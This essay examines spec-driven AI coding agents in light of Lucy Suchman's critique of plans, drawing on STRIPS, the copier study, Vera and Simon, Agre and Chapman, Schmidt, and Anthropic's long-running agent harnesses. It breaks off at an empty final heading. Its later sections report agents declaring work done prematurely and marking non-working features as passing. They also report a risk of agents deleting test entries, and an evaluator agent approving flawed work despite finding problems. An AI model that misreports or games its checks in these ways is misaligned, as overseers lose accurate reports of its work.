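# Spec-driven AI agents and the situated-action critique of plans

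## Written specifications for agents, and the claim that plans do not control action

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands until a piece of software works or the attempt fails. Research agents do much the same with papers, data and experiments. Both can now work for hours or days on one job, and few people want to supervise them for that long. So people write in advance a specification of what to build or find out, a list of tasks drawn from it, and a file of rules for the whole project. Developers call this spec-driven development.

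The practice assumes that a written plan can do a good deal. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1987) argued that plans do not control what people do. She held that people consult plans but work out their actual course of action in circumstances that no plan fully anticipates, which she called situated action. She was criticizing the artificial intelligence of her day, whose programs drew up plans and then executed them. At first sight, agents that turn a written specification into working software seem either to refute her view or to offer a new way to test it.

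### The planning model

Suchman's book began as a doctoral thesis, also titled *Plans and Situated Actions*. In it, Suchman (1985) described the position she was attacking, which she called the planning model. In this model, acting means finding a path from the present state of the world to the actor's goal. The description of an action covers what must be true before it can happen, what will be true afterwards, and which smaller actions make it up. A plan is a chain of actions, each of which sets up the conditions for the next. If the world turns out differently than expected, the actor makes a new plan and follows it.

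An early machine of this type was Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute began building in the mid-1960s to move through rooms and carry objects between them. Its planner, STRIPS, worked backwards from the goal. To get a box into the next room, it searched for an action that would put the box there, then for actions that would satisfy that action's preconditions, and so on until it reached the robot's current state. A second program, PLANEX, monitored execution mostly by tracking the plan, with little checking of the robot itself. When a step was completed, PLANEX recorded that the robot had made the matching move, added a margin of error to its estimate of the robot's position, and used a camera only when the accumulated error had grown large enough.

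Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, from the 1970s, left execution to a human apprentice. The program gave an instruction and asked whether the step was complete. It treated "yes" as evidence that the apprentice had understood and carried out the instruction, and "no" as a request for more detail. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson extended the same idea to everyday life with stored "scripts" for occasions such as a restaurant meal. Each script included typical obstacles and their remedies.

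All of these programs are based on what one can call the control view, in which a plan determines action step by step and a departure from it is an error or an exception.

### The photocopier study

In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded second edition of 2007, Suchman describes how her study began. She had come to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in 1979 as a doctoral student. Customers were complaining that a large new copier was "too complicated", although the advertising promised that they need only press a green button. She persuaded her colleagues to install one at the centre, filmed scientists and engineers struggling with it, and concluded that their trouble was the general one of making sense of an unfamiliar machine. Her colleagues meanwhile used the planning model to build an "expert help system", a computer attached to the copier that would coach people through a job.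 She filmed people using that too, including some eminent computer scientists.

The help system first asked about the originals and the copies wanted. It used the answers to fill in what Suchman called a job specification, used the specification to select a plan, and displayed the plan on a screen one instruction at a time. To copy a page of a bound journal, for instance, the user had to raise the document handler, lay the journal face down on the glass, slide a cover over it and press Start. The program started from the last step, checked whether its preconditions held, and worked back until it found a condition that the user had not yet met. That condition determined the next instruction.

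Everything therefore depended on the sensors, which could register very little. They could detect a raised handler, a closed cover or a pressed button, but not whether a document lay on the glass, what the copies looked like, or what the users said to each other. Suchman compared the machine's access to its users with a view through a keyhole. To show how limited that access was, she laid out her transcripts in four columns. These held the talk and actions that the machine did not detect, the few actions that it did, the displays that the users saw, and the designers' reason for each display.

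The system's limited information about its users was sometimes enough. When two users wanted to redo a job with the image reduced, the system skipped the instructions they had already carried out and went straight to Start. It did so because the cover was still closed, which the designers had taken to mean that the user was ready to print.

Later on the same tape, the same mechanism left the users stuck. To make two-sided copies of a bound document, they first had to make a loose master copy. They had done that and now needed to copy the loose pages. But their job specification still described a bound document, so the screen displayed the instruction to raise the handler and start on the original again. One of them suggested lifting the handler and putting it back down: "Maybe it'll think we're done." They solved the problem by changing their answer to the question of whether the document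 was bound.

Suchman named two kinds of trouble. In a false alarm, users see an error where none exists. Two users who had asked for five copies found one in the tray and stopped, unsure what to do. The single copy was part of the master, as the designers intended, and because the program had detected no fault, it offered no remedy. In a garden path, users make an error and nothing alerts them. Two people who wanted four copies of a multi-page document put in only the first page, as older copiers had required. The sensors detected paper in the handler, the machine made four copies of that page, and the display showed that the copies were ready.

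These recordings cannot show how often such a system fails, because Suchman picked tasks that she had seen give trouble and filmed only first-time users. In the second edition she described the work as "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry". The tapes are much better evidence of how it fails. The same rule, by which the user's intention is inferred from the state of the machine, produced both the smooth run and the dead end.

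Suchman thought that no improvement to the copier's interface or instructions, including the better sensors an engineer might suggest, would remove the work of making sense of them. Her reasons concern plans in general.

### Plans as resources

The 1987 book opens with two navigators, an example Suchman took from the anthropologists Thomas Gladwin and Gerald Berreman. The European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. The Trukese navigator, from the Pacific islands of Truk, sets off and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman concluded that everybody, including the European, acts like the Trukese navigator, because nobody fully anticipates the circumstances and they keep changing. She favoured this over two other possible conclusions, that different cultures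 have different ways of acting and that only some activities need plans. In her view, called the resource view, a plan is "a weak resource for what is primarily ad hoc activity".

Suchman's argument is in part that plans have to be vague before the event. She borrowed an exercise from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had students write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood. He kept asking for more precision, but each clarification needed further clarification, and the students gave up. The same problem arises with instructions. Whoever follows them must work out what they mean for the particular cover and latch at hand, and extra wording does not remove that work. Similarly, a shopping list specifies what should be in the bag at the end, but not which aisle to take first or how to choose between two brands.

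If a job succeeds, its instructions can serve afterwards as a description of what happened, but that description leaves out everything else people did. Suchman's example comes from Amerine and Bilmes's study of third-grade science lessons, in which children decided that one of two equivalent pans of water was "luckier" and rushed to use it. A report of the experiment based on its instructions would not mention the lucky pan. Suchman writes in her thesis that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". In the book she compares a plan to a map, which does not control the traveller, and writes that "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions". Svein (2023) quotes this comparison at the head of *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, a lecture note from the University of Oslo.

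Suchman accepted that people make plans and that plans help them. Her evidence supports some parts of her claim better than others. The copier tapes show, at close range, people working out what instructions mean. The much larger thesis that all purposeful action is situated rests mainly on philosophical argument and on sociologists' studies of conversation, and cognitive scientists such as Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon disputed it. Twenty years later Suchman described the lasting problem more modestly, saying that written prescriptions "presuppose contingent forms of action that they cannot fully specify".

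The plan in the copier did control the machine. It directly determined what appeared on the screen, but the person had to discover what the instructions required. This matters for present-day agents because an agent with a specification is in the person's position.

### What an agent works from

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces a continuation. The model cannot open a file on its own, so the software around it, called the harness, runs commands for it. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, which are commands such as reading a file, changing a line or running the tests. When the model's output contains a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from the longer text. This tool loop repeats until the model produces an answer without a call or the harness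 stops the run.

The text has a maximum length, called the context window. Apart from the model's training, only the text in the window affects the next output, so a decision made three hours ago matters only if some trace of it is still there. Long jobs overflow the window, and harnesses handle this differently. Files on disk survive and the agent can reread them, which is one practical reason to write plans down. In *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide for practitioners, Piskala (2026) recommends specifications partly because they divide a large problem into parts that fit in the window.

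An instruction file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, enters the context window at the start of every session. It might contain the command that runs the tests, or the name of a library to avoid. A specification describes what the result of one piece of work should do, and a task file divides that work into ordered steps, which the agent ticks off. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) notes that instruction files are relevant to every session in a codebase, while specifications are relevant only to tasks that create or change the function in question. All of these files are usually written in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. No compiler enforces them, and the model receives them as more text in its context window.

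### From specification to code

Take a small feature, photo uploads. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, which introduced a toolkit named Spec Kit, and Piskala both start from the bare request to add photo sharing to an app. That request leaves the model to guess at formats, size limits and permissions. Piskala's specified version has these rules:

- Users can upload JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 megabytes.
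- The app stores them in S3, Amazon's storage service, under keys that begin with the user's ID.
- Only the uploader can delete a photo.
- On upload, the app shrinks each photo to at most 1,024 pixels in its larger dimension.

The September 2025 version of Spec Kit takes a feature from idea to code in four stages. In the first, called "specify", the developer describes the feature in a few sentences, and the agent expands them into a specification of who will use it, for what, and what success looks like. The specification leaves out technology until the plan stage, when the developer names the required architecture and constraints and the agent writes a technical plan. Strictly speaking, the rule about Amazon's storage service therefore belongs in the plan. This boundary is hard to keep in practice, and Böckeler was frequently unsure when to describe only function and when to add technical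 detail while trying Spec Kit.

At the tasks stage the agent breaks both documents into pieces small enough to build and test separately. For the photos, the task file might begin like this:

1. Create an upload endpoint that accepts JPEG and PNG files.
2. Reject files larger than 10 megabytes and show the limit.
3. Resize accepted photos and store them under the user's ID.
4. Let the uploader, and nobody else, delete a photo.

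In the next phase, implement, the agent works through the list and the developer reviews each change. GitHub also instructs developers to check the documents along the way and to move to the next phase only after validating the current one.

Before the first feature, the developer sets up a "constitution", Spec Kit's version of an instruction file, with principles that apply to every change. Templates add checklists to the other documents that cover open questions and breaches of the constitution. But a model interprets the checklists, so, as Böckeler points out, there is no guarantee that the work will meet them.

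Kiro, Amazon's development environment, divides the same progression into three documents, for requirements, design and tasks. Each requirement is a user story with acceptance criteria. One for the photos might read roughly, "As a member, I want to upload a photo so that my friends can see it. Given a file of 12 megabytes, when I upload it, then the app refuses it." The design document Kiro produced for Böckeler covered components, data models, error handling and testing. Each task lists the numbers of the requirements it addresses, and the developer can run tasks one by one and inspect the changes after each. Kiro's instruction files, called "steering", describe the product, the code structure and the technology.

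Even small tasks can produce long specifications. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced a requirements document with four user stories and sixteen acceptance criteria. For a mid-sized feature, Spec Kit produced so much repetitive Markdown that she would rather have reviewed code. Her trials were short, and she warned that the tools were changing fast.

### How much authority a specification has

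Böckeler found that the tools handle the specification in three different ways once the code exists, and Piskala uses the same names for them. Suppose that six months later the photo size limit has to rise from 10 megabytes to 20.

Under a spec-first approach, the specification guided the original work but no longer governs the code. The developer has an agent change the limit in the code, and the old document, if anybody kept it, still lists the limit as 10. A spec-anchored team changes the specification and the code together, and tests derived from the specification fail if the two disagree. Piskala considers this approach the best choice for most production systems. With spec-as-source, people edit only the specification, so the developer changes the limit there and regenerates the code. Car makers already do this with Simulink, a modelling tool that generates certified C code for control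 systems.

Simulink models are formal, but the company Tessl was trying spec-as-source with natural-language specifications when Böckeler tested its framework, then in private beta. Each specification produced one code file, which began with a comment forbidding edits. Böckeler generated code several times from the same specification and got different results, so she kept making the specification more specific to get repeatable code.

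Spec Kit and Kiro require less than this. The Kiro examples Böckeler found use a specification for a single task and leave open whether it is maintained afterward. Spec Kit is harder to classify. GitHub calls specifications "living, executable artifacts" and encourages developers to refine them when something does not make sense. But Spec Kit opens a new branch, a separate line of changes in the repository, for every specification, so Böckeler infers that a specification lasts only as long as one change request. In the same announcement, GitHub also makes the stronger claim that the specification "determines what gets built".

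Spec Kit and Kiro turn a feature specification into a plan, and the plan into tasks for an agent to follow. The copier's help system worked similarly, turning a job specification into a plan and then into instructions for a person to follow. If the specification really does determine what gets built, the view that plans control action, which Suchman attacked in 1987, has returned as a working method.

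## What would refute the critique and what would confirm it

When an agent turns a specification into working software, the specification may have fixed each step, or the agent may have read it as a person reads directions, filling gaps and departing from it where it did not fit. The finished software can look the same in both cases. In the decade after Suchman's book, her critics and allies argued about this difference in people and robots, and their papers contain most of what one needs to tell the two cases apart.

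### Vera and Simon's case for plans

Vera and Simon (1993), at Carnegie Mellon University, attacked the critique directly in *Situated Action*, defending the theory that thinking consists of operations on symbols. They define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something, such as an object, a movement or another symbol. A "physical symbol system", which can be a brain or a computer, stores these patterns, forms new ones from what it senses, and produces others that trigger movements. Vera and Simon thought Suchman and several other writers had denied that such systems, and the plans they build, explain everyday behaviour.

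Vera and Simon criticized one of Suchman's examples. She had written that someone about to canoe through rapids may plan a route beforehand, but when it comes to handling the canoe will "effectively abandon the plan and fall back on whatever skills are available". Vera and Simon replied that experienced canoeists would find this very hard to believe. They noted that stunt performers often say 99 percent of their work is planning, because planning keeps them from getting hurt. They argued that a canoeist who is likely to have to abandon the route should not attempt it, and that experts who do abandon theirs sometimes die.

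Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides define "plan" differently. For Vera and Simon, most plans are strategies, which determine each action from current information about the situation. A good plan for canoeing through rapids consists of a rough path and some ways of getting back to it. The canoeist leaves the path when necessary to avoid a rock, then returns to it. Similarly, a chess master looks many moves ahead to choose one move, then thinks again after the opponent replies. Such a plan allows for improvisation and also reduces the need for it, since a well-chosen path leads to fewer emergencies.

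Their evidence was mostly computer programs that simulate human problem solving, together with experiments on people. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beginners often choose each move by looking at where the disks are, but with practice they tend to plan the movement of whole stacks. This counts against the view that skilled people stop planning, although a puzzle in which nothing unexpected can happen is about the most favourable case for planning.

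Vera and Simon took Suchman to deny any causal relation between plans and actions. She claimed only that plans do not determine the course of action "in any strong sense". She also said that the purpose of plans is to put people in a position to exploit some circumstances and avoid others. Vera and Simon conceded in a footnote that, on the same page as her canoe example, she allows a plan to determine the conditions from which the action starts. So both sides agree that the canoeist plans a route and dodges rocks that were not in the plan, but they disagree about whether the dodging is part of the plan.

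In *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, Suchman (1993) answered them in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, and she drew on that issue again for the opening chapter of her 2007 edition. There she clarifies that planning is itself an activity. People make plans in particular places, for particular purposes, with whatever information they have, so a canoeist studying the rapids from the bank is acting in circumstances just as much as one in the water. She did not withdraw the original objection. A chapter she added to the new edition, *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices*, begins from her argument against treating a plan, or any other prescriptive representation, as a specification.

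This clarification affects what counts as evidence about agents. Suppose a developer watches an agent fail five times, rewrites the specification after each failure, and gets a clean run on the sixth attempt. The final specification worked because the developer had learned from the five failures what to put in it, which someone who looks only at the sixth run would not see.

William Clancey, who also replied in that issue, thought Vera and Simon had confused two kinds of symbol. In *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) called it a category error to treat structures in the brain as similar in kind to the symbols people write and read. The distinction is useful here, whatever its merits as neuroscience. A language model with tools arguably meets Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol system, since it takes in patterns and emits others that set off actions. But the specification is a text outside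 the model, and it is an open question how far that text determines what the model does.

### Programs and directions

Agre and Chapman, at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had already asked the narrower question of how anybody uses a plan. *What are plans for?* (1988) contrasted two answers, plan-as-program and plan-as-communication.

If a plan is a program, using it means running it. A piece of software called the executive performs the steps in order, checks the conditions listed in the plan, and hands control back to the planner when something goes wrong. It has no information about the task beyond the plan. In Agre and Chapman's summary, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb".

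They gave four reasons to doubt that this could work outside simple simulated worlds. First, building such a plan amounts to automatic programming, and Chapman had proved that the problem gets rapidly harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. Second, the world changes independently of the plan. A person going to the kitchen for a pen may find the kitchen door closed, or notice a pen on a desk just outside it, but an executive can respond only if the planner anticipated this. Third, a dumb executive needs every detail spelled out, which nobody can do in a realistic setting. Fourth, the executive has to work out which things in front of it the plan refers to. This is easy if the things are blocks with bar codes, but suitcases at an airport are harder to tell apart.

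Some systems of the time dealt with surprises by going back to the planner for a new plan. Agre and Chapman compared this to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction. Such a system checks its surroundings only when its plan fails, so it misses the pen on the desk.

They proposed instead that using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. Agre's example was the walk of about three blocks from his flat in Boston to the subway. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who did not know the area all found the station, although Essex Street had no sign near that corner, a fence forced them into a short detour, and the directions left out a second street that they had to cross. They also had to avoid mistaking a driveway or a parking lot for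 the "first right". They could tell which hill the directions meant because only one was visible from where they stood.

Agre and Chapman also filmed people playing cooperative video games, and found that players often carried out an instruction without following it literally. After one player called "Turn left!", the other might first go on to the next doorway, or turn right to kill a monster that would otherwise shoot her in the back. If the only possible turn was to the right, she might assume that her partner had said the wrong word, and turn right without comment. In another game, a player pointed to an imaginary line on the screen and said not to go below it. Everybody eventually went below it, though nobody had withdrawn the instruction, because they all understood that it was time to attack the monsters on the other side.

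Three successful walks are limited evidence, and the players were skilled people looking at the same screen. The examples do show that instructions can leave out most of what has to happen and still work, provided that the writer and reader share enough understanding. Agre and Chapman suspected that this is true of all plans, including those people make for themselves. Plans of that kind matter for agents, which often write their own task files and return to them after much of the earlier text has left the context window.

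Coding agents have also changed the balance between the two answers. The executive is no longer dumb, because the same language model can write the task file and carry it out, and it has learned a lot about the kind of software it is building. A developer can therefore leave out details that a 1980s executive would have needed in writing. But this solves the problem of detail by giving up the assumption that made the plan a program, because the text does not control the steps that the agent supplies.

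### When a written procedure works as a script

Kjeld Schmidt, who studied cooperative work in Denmark, accepted much of Suchman's argument but thought that she and her readers had generalised it too far. *Of maps and scripts* (Schmidt 1999, first given as a conference paper in 1997) begins with the evidence. Before the copier study, Suchman had described two accounting clerks trying to find out what the company owed a supplier. The original purchase order and the first page of an invoice were missing. The clerks pieced together what had happened, then filled in the records to look as the standard procedure required. Suchman concluded that the orderly procedure was a product of the office's work and not a structure behind it.

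Schmidt objected that this was a recovery from a breakdown. It shows what clerks do with a procedure when the paperwork has gone wrong, but not how they handle the ordinary invoices the procedure was designed for. The copier study is open to a similar complaint because its tasks were hand-picked to be troublesome.

He then described procedures that do much more than a map does. A flight-deck checklist fixes in advance which checks a crew makes before take-off or landing, and in what order, so that pilots do every step exactly once. At a factory he called Repro Equipment, workers used a kanban system, in which a card travels with each container of parts. When a worker further down the line has used up the parts, the card goes back to the station that makes them as an order for another batch. The card gives the part number and the quantity, and the worker who receives it makes that batch without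 negotiating or looking for reasons not to.

Schmidt called such a procedure a script. It works because someone has already figured out how the tasks depend on one another. Thousands of parts compete for the same machines, and no worker could recalculate the priorities every time a container ran empty.

Even so, the workers at Repro sometimes broke the rules. The system could not cope with large swings in demand, and it would order more of a rare part that nobody was likely to need for months. When the forklift driver heard about a rush order for something else, he might keep the card for the rare part in his back pocket for a while. When the managers found out, they approved enthusiastically, and the chief executive said that without these workers the company would have gone bust. The workers never abandoned the system, though. Once they put a card back into circulation, the usual rules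 applied again.

Schmidt inferred that scripts are normative, not causal. They set out what competent people are supposed to do next, and people rely on them unless they have good reason not to. He also gave conditions under which a document can work as a script. It must be possible to work out in advance how the tasks depend on one another. The people using the document must agree on what it means and answer to one another for following it. The situation must also be one the document was designed for, because in a breakdown the same procedure may be no more than a map.

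Software projects have scripts too. At Foss Electric, a Danish manufacturer of instruments for testing milk, programmers who had worked alone or in pairs suddenly had to write about 200,000 lines of code in a group of eleven. The project nearly gave up its software goals. The programmers got it under control partly with a bug report form and fixed procedures for reporting, classifying and correcting faults.

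An agent's specification usually mixes scripts and maps. The instruction to reject photos larger than 10 megabytes can work as a script, because it leaves little to interpret and a test can check it. The instruction to let members share photos with their friends is closer to a map, because somebody still has to decide who counts as a friend and what sharing involves. A single verdict on the whole specification could therefore hide opposite results for different lines.

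### What an agent's success could show

With these distinctions in hand, one can restate the present dispute as a choice among three positions.

The boldest claim is that an agent which finishes long work from a document shows that plans can control action. This fits what GitHub says about its toolkit, that the specification determines what gets built. Vera and Simon's account supports this claim better than the plan-as-program view does, because their account doesn't require the agent to follow fixed steps. A task file can give the agent subgoals to return to after each obstacle, much as the canoeist returns to the path.

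Finishing a task does not show that a plan controlled the agent's actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) points out that a run can reach its goal even after an illegal action, so a success rate alone does not show that an agent can plan. In its tests, language models received puzzles described in ordinary language, and a hidden formal model of each puzzle was used to check every action. When a system had to produce a complete plan before acting, the best configuration solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks. When an agent acted step by step, no model solved more than 40 percent, although it was free to make a complete plan first and then follow it. Most of the failures came from attempting an action that was impossible in the current state, and the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it.

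Those percentages probably understate what coding agents can do now. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and is now old. A single impossible action also ended the run, whereas a coding agent whose command fails usually gets an error message and another try. An agent that can retry might finish because errors do little harm and it can keep trying until the tests pass, a possibility that neither Suchman nor her critics had much reason to consider. In that case, much of the success that a reader might attribute to the specification, or to the agent's grasp of it, would be due to the test suite.

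A different position is that the agent interprets the document, as people do. This is Agre and Chapman's plan-as-communication, and they came close to predicting it. Their program Pengi played a video game with no plans at all, and they thought a harder game might require it to consult one. They wrote that this plan might consist of natural language "or something very much like it", because Pengi was not dumb like a programming language interpreter. It is doubtful, though, whether an agent interprets a document as people do. The directions to the subway worked for people who knew from long experience what a street, a hill and a driveway are. Whether a model shares enough understanding with whoever wrote the specification has to be checked case by case, and Agre and Chapman themselves did not know whether their questions have the same answers for robots as for people.

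One can also argue that language models cannot test Suchman's critique, which concerned people and the planners of her day, such as STRIPS. A language model is not a person, and it does not search through preconditions as STRIPS did. On this view, we cannot defend the old planners by pointing to a language model's successes or draw conclusions about people from its failures.

No experiment on agents can show whether human action is situated, and agents that succeed by interpreting instructions would not vindicate STRIPS. But Suchman's argument that plans have to be vague applies to written plans as such, and her 1985 report criticises AI researchers for treating the vagueness as a defect to remedy. If she was right, the vagueness should remain for any reader, including software. Agents are unusually convenient for testing this part of the critique. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*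 (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) notes that earlier planning systems left no written account of themselves, while today's agents leave a stated plan, a log of actions and a final report that can be compared.

### Whether any result could count against Suchman

A sceptic may say that no comparison can test the critique. If the agent follows its specification, Suchman's defenders can say that it interpreted the text well, and if it departs from the specification, they can say that plans do not control action. Because the critique would fit both outcomes, it would not predict what agents will do.

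Suchman's text is open to this objection. She writes in the chapter *Plans* that one can always project or reconstruct a course of action in terms of prior intentions. If that is always possible, then an action that appears to follow a plan is no evidence that the plan produced it. The reasoning has some merit, since people do tidy up their accounts afterwards, as the accounting clerks did. But without limits on its use, a critic could use it to dismiss every apparent success of a plan as an illusion.

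Vera and Simon's version of the control view has the same defect. If a plan is a strategy that includes ways of recovering from deviations, the canoeist who leaves the path is still following the plan, and so is the one who gets out and carries the canoe. They did say that whether a given behaviour is situated is an empirical question, with different answers for different behaviours. But if a plan covers every possible response, no behaviour could count as evidence against their view.

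For agents we can avoid this problem, because the plan is a file and we can count only what the file contains as part of the plan. Suppose an agent builds an app that retries a failed upload three times. The retries are credited to the specification if it states them, but not if the agent added them because it had learned from other software that uploads fail. This test is stricter than Vera and Simon would have liked, but it matches the claims that people make for specifications. It also matches Suchman's standard for the planning model, that the structure of the plan should capture the parts of the action and the relations between them.

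Judging departures takes more care. Schmidt, following the sociologist Egon Bittner, warned investigators not to impose their own literal reading of a rule and then conclude that people break it. The forklift driver violated the kanban system if its rules are read literally, but he did his job well as his managers understood them. So a skipped step in a task file departs from the text, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the author wanted and on the consequences of skipping it.

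Both views then predict how often something happens and what follows from it. The table lists these predictions for five kinds of observation. "Repair" here means bringing the document and the situation back into agreement, whether a person or the agent does it.

| Observation | What the control view predicts | What the resource view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen specification finished without repair | Common, and more so as the text gets more detailed. The log contains the planned steps in the planned order. | Common only in familiar, stable work. Elsewhere it is rare, and the log contains many steps that nobody planned. |
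| Departures that cost nothing | Rare. Skipping or reordering steps usually makes the result worse. | Common. The agent skips, reorders and adds steps, and the result is as good as when it keeps to the text. |
| Departures that cause failure | The main source of failure. Holding the agent to the text removes most of it. | One source among several. Holding the agent to the text prevents some failures and causes others. |
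| Text followed against the facts | Frequent, because the text determines the action. A more complete text removes the harm. | Infrequent in competent agents, and harmful where it happens. A more complete text reduces the harm but does not remove it. |
| Specifications rewritten mid-run | Exceptional. Somebody corrects a faulty plan, and the work then follows the new text. | Ordinary. The text changes because of what the work has brought to light, sometimes after the code has changed. |

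The resource view would be seriously weakened if agents regularly finished unfamiliar work from a spec that nobody changed, and if their logs closely matched the plan. The same success in routine work would count for less, because Schmidt had already shown that people can follow scripts in such work. It would still count against Suchman's wording, since she compared plans in general to maps.

A claim that the specification was frozen is also hard to verify. The text has to stay the same throughout the run, and nobody may steer the agent by other means. A developer who types "no, use the other library" has made a repair even if the file never changes. Checking the claim therefore requires the file's history and the messages people sent during the run, as well as the finished code.

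Departures from the plan that do no harm are the best evidence for the resource view, provided that the comparison is fair. An agent may depart from the plan mostly on easy tasks, where almost anything works, so ideally one would run the same task several times and compare the runs that followed the plan with those that did not. For departures that end in failure, the useful experiment is to force the agent to follow each step. A substantially higher success rate would support the control view, while new failures caused by steps that did not fit the case would support the resource view.

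If agents usually followed their text even when it contradicted the facts, the result would be mixed. It would fit the control view as a description of what agents do, but it would also support Suchman's warning about what happens when a machine acts on a plan without access to the situation. The copier's help system behaved this way, since its plan controlled the display and still led people astray. Counting such a result as a plain win for either side would confuse whether the text controls the agent with whether that control produces good work.

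Revisions are the easiest of the five to misread, because the control view allows for new plans. A planner that stops, writes a new plan and executes it is still in control. The order of events helps to interpret a revision. If the specification changes first and the code follows, the specification may still control the work, but if the agent changes the code and then edits the specification to match, the specification has become a record of what happened.

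A further test, based on Agre and Chapman's remark about the dumb executive, applies to every row of the table: give a weak model and a strong model the same detailed specification. If the specification controls the work, the strong model should do only a little better, because the intelligence went into writing the specification. If the specification is a resource, the strong model should do much better, and its lead should be largest where the specification leaves the most unsaid. If the weak model did nearly as well on long and unfamiliar jobs, that would be about as close to a refutation of the resource view as tests on agents can provide.

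## How a specification is carried through a long run

In a run of several hours, a specification can stop affecting the work because it is no longer in the context window. To know what an agent is following late in the run, one has to examine how the harness or the agent reloads the specification and what else guides the work.

### Loading, compaction and restart

In the photo upload example, the harness loads the instruction file at the start of the session, and the agent opens the specification and the task file. Two hours later, the agent has built the upload endpoint and the size check and is halfway through the resizing. By now the context window also contains the files the agent has opened and the output of its tests, and it is nearly full.

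One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and the same agent continues from the shorter history. Another is a context reset, which clears the window and starts a new agent. The new agent reads a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps.

A summary is a paraphrase, so compaction can change the specification the agent works from without anyone editing the file. If the summary mentions a size limit but leaves out the 10 megabytes, the agent has to reopen the file to find the number, and there may be nothing to prompt it to do so. After a reset, the new agent depends on what the previous one wrote down. Anthropic found that resets also make a run more complicated, slower and more expensive.

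Compaction alone fell short in the tests described in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). The engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest coding models, in a loop with little more than a request to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat site. The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done, with no feature list in the short request to check against.

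Whether compaction or a reset works better depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be approaching the limit of its context window, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not prevent this, so resets became essential. Opus 4.5 largely did not have this problem, and a later harness went back to one continuous session with compaction. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its current models, again suggests considering a fresh window, because these models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files.

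### A list that the agent may not rewrite

The first session in Anthropic's 2025 harness only prepares files for later sessions. Its agent, the "initializer", writes a progress file, a list of features and a script that starts the app. It also makes the first commit in git, which records each version of the code. For the claude.ai clone, the initializer listed more than 200 features and marked them all as failing.

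An entry for photo uploads might contain the description "The app refuses a photo larger than 10 megabytes", the steps to test it (choose a 12-megabyte file, press upload, check that a message shows the limit), and a "passes" field set to false.

Anthropic instructs the later sessions to change only the "passes" field and strongly warns them against removing or editing tests. The engineers also chose JSON, a rigid data format, over Markdown because the model was less likely to improperly alter or overwrite a JSON file. An agent that cannot get a feature to work could otherwise complete the list by deleting the entry. But the limit is only an instruction, which the model may not follow.

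Every later session starts in roughly the same way:

1. Confirm the working directory, which is the only place where the agent may edit files.
2. Read the git log and the progress file to find out what earlier sessions did.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that does not yet pass.
4. Start the app and test its basic functions before adding anything new.

The agent then builds that one feature, tests it, marks it as passing, commits the code and adds a summary to the progress file. If a change turns out to be bad, a later session can go back to an earlier commit.

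This design keeps a list of required results, and in each session the agent works out how to achieve the next one. The agent resembles Vera and Simon's canoeist more than Agre and Chapman's dumb executive.

The list would be of little use without good tests. Claude often marked a feature as complete after running some tests or sending a request to the server, even though the feature did not work for someone using the app. Results improved greatly once the engineers gave Claude a tool for operating the app through a browser. The tool still had blind spots, as the copier's sensors did. It could not detect the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

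### A second agent as inspector

In a later harness, Anthropic split the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the app, and an evaluator clicks through the running app and grades it. Anthropic told the planner to focus on the product and the high-level design, because an error in a detailed technical plan would spread into everything built on it. The stated aim was to constrain what the agents had to deliver and "let them figure out the path as they worked".

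That leaves a gap between the specification and anything one can test. To close it, the generator and evaluator exchanged proposals and replies in files before each stage until they agreed on a contract defining what "done" would mean. For a program that lets users make retro video games, the planner turned one sentence into 16 features spread over ten stages. The contract for the third stage had 27 criteria.

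A single agent given the same sentence built a game maker in which the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost. With only one comparison on one request, we can't tell whether the specification, the contracts or the evaluator made the difference. According to the post, a first attempt to simplify the harness drastically did not reproduce its performance, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered.

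Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, a stronger model, dividing the work into stages was unnecessary. The planner was still useful because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an app with fewer features. The evaluator now inspected the work only after the generator had finished.

The next test was a music production program, which took about four hours and $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. But in the first inspection, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, although the specification explicitly called for these features. In a second inspection, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

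Even with a complete specification in a context window that a capable model could handle, the generator built a feature that looked right but did not work. The evaluator caught this by comparing the running app with the specification. In early runs, the evaluator had found real problems but then justified approving the work anyway. The author read its logs, identified where its judgement differed from a human's, and rewrote its prompt over several rounds. Some of the specification's apparent authority therefore came from human judgement that the author had written into the evaluator's prompt.

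### A plan that the agent must rewrite

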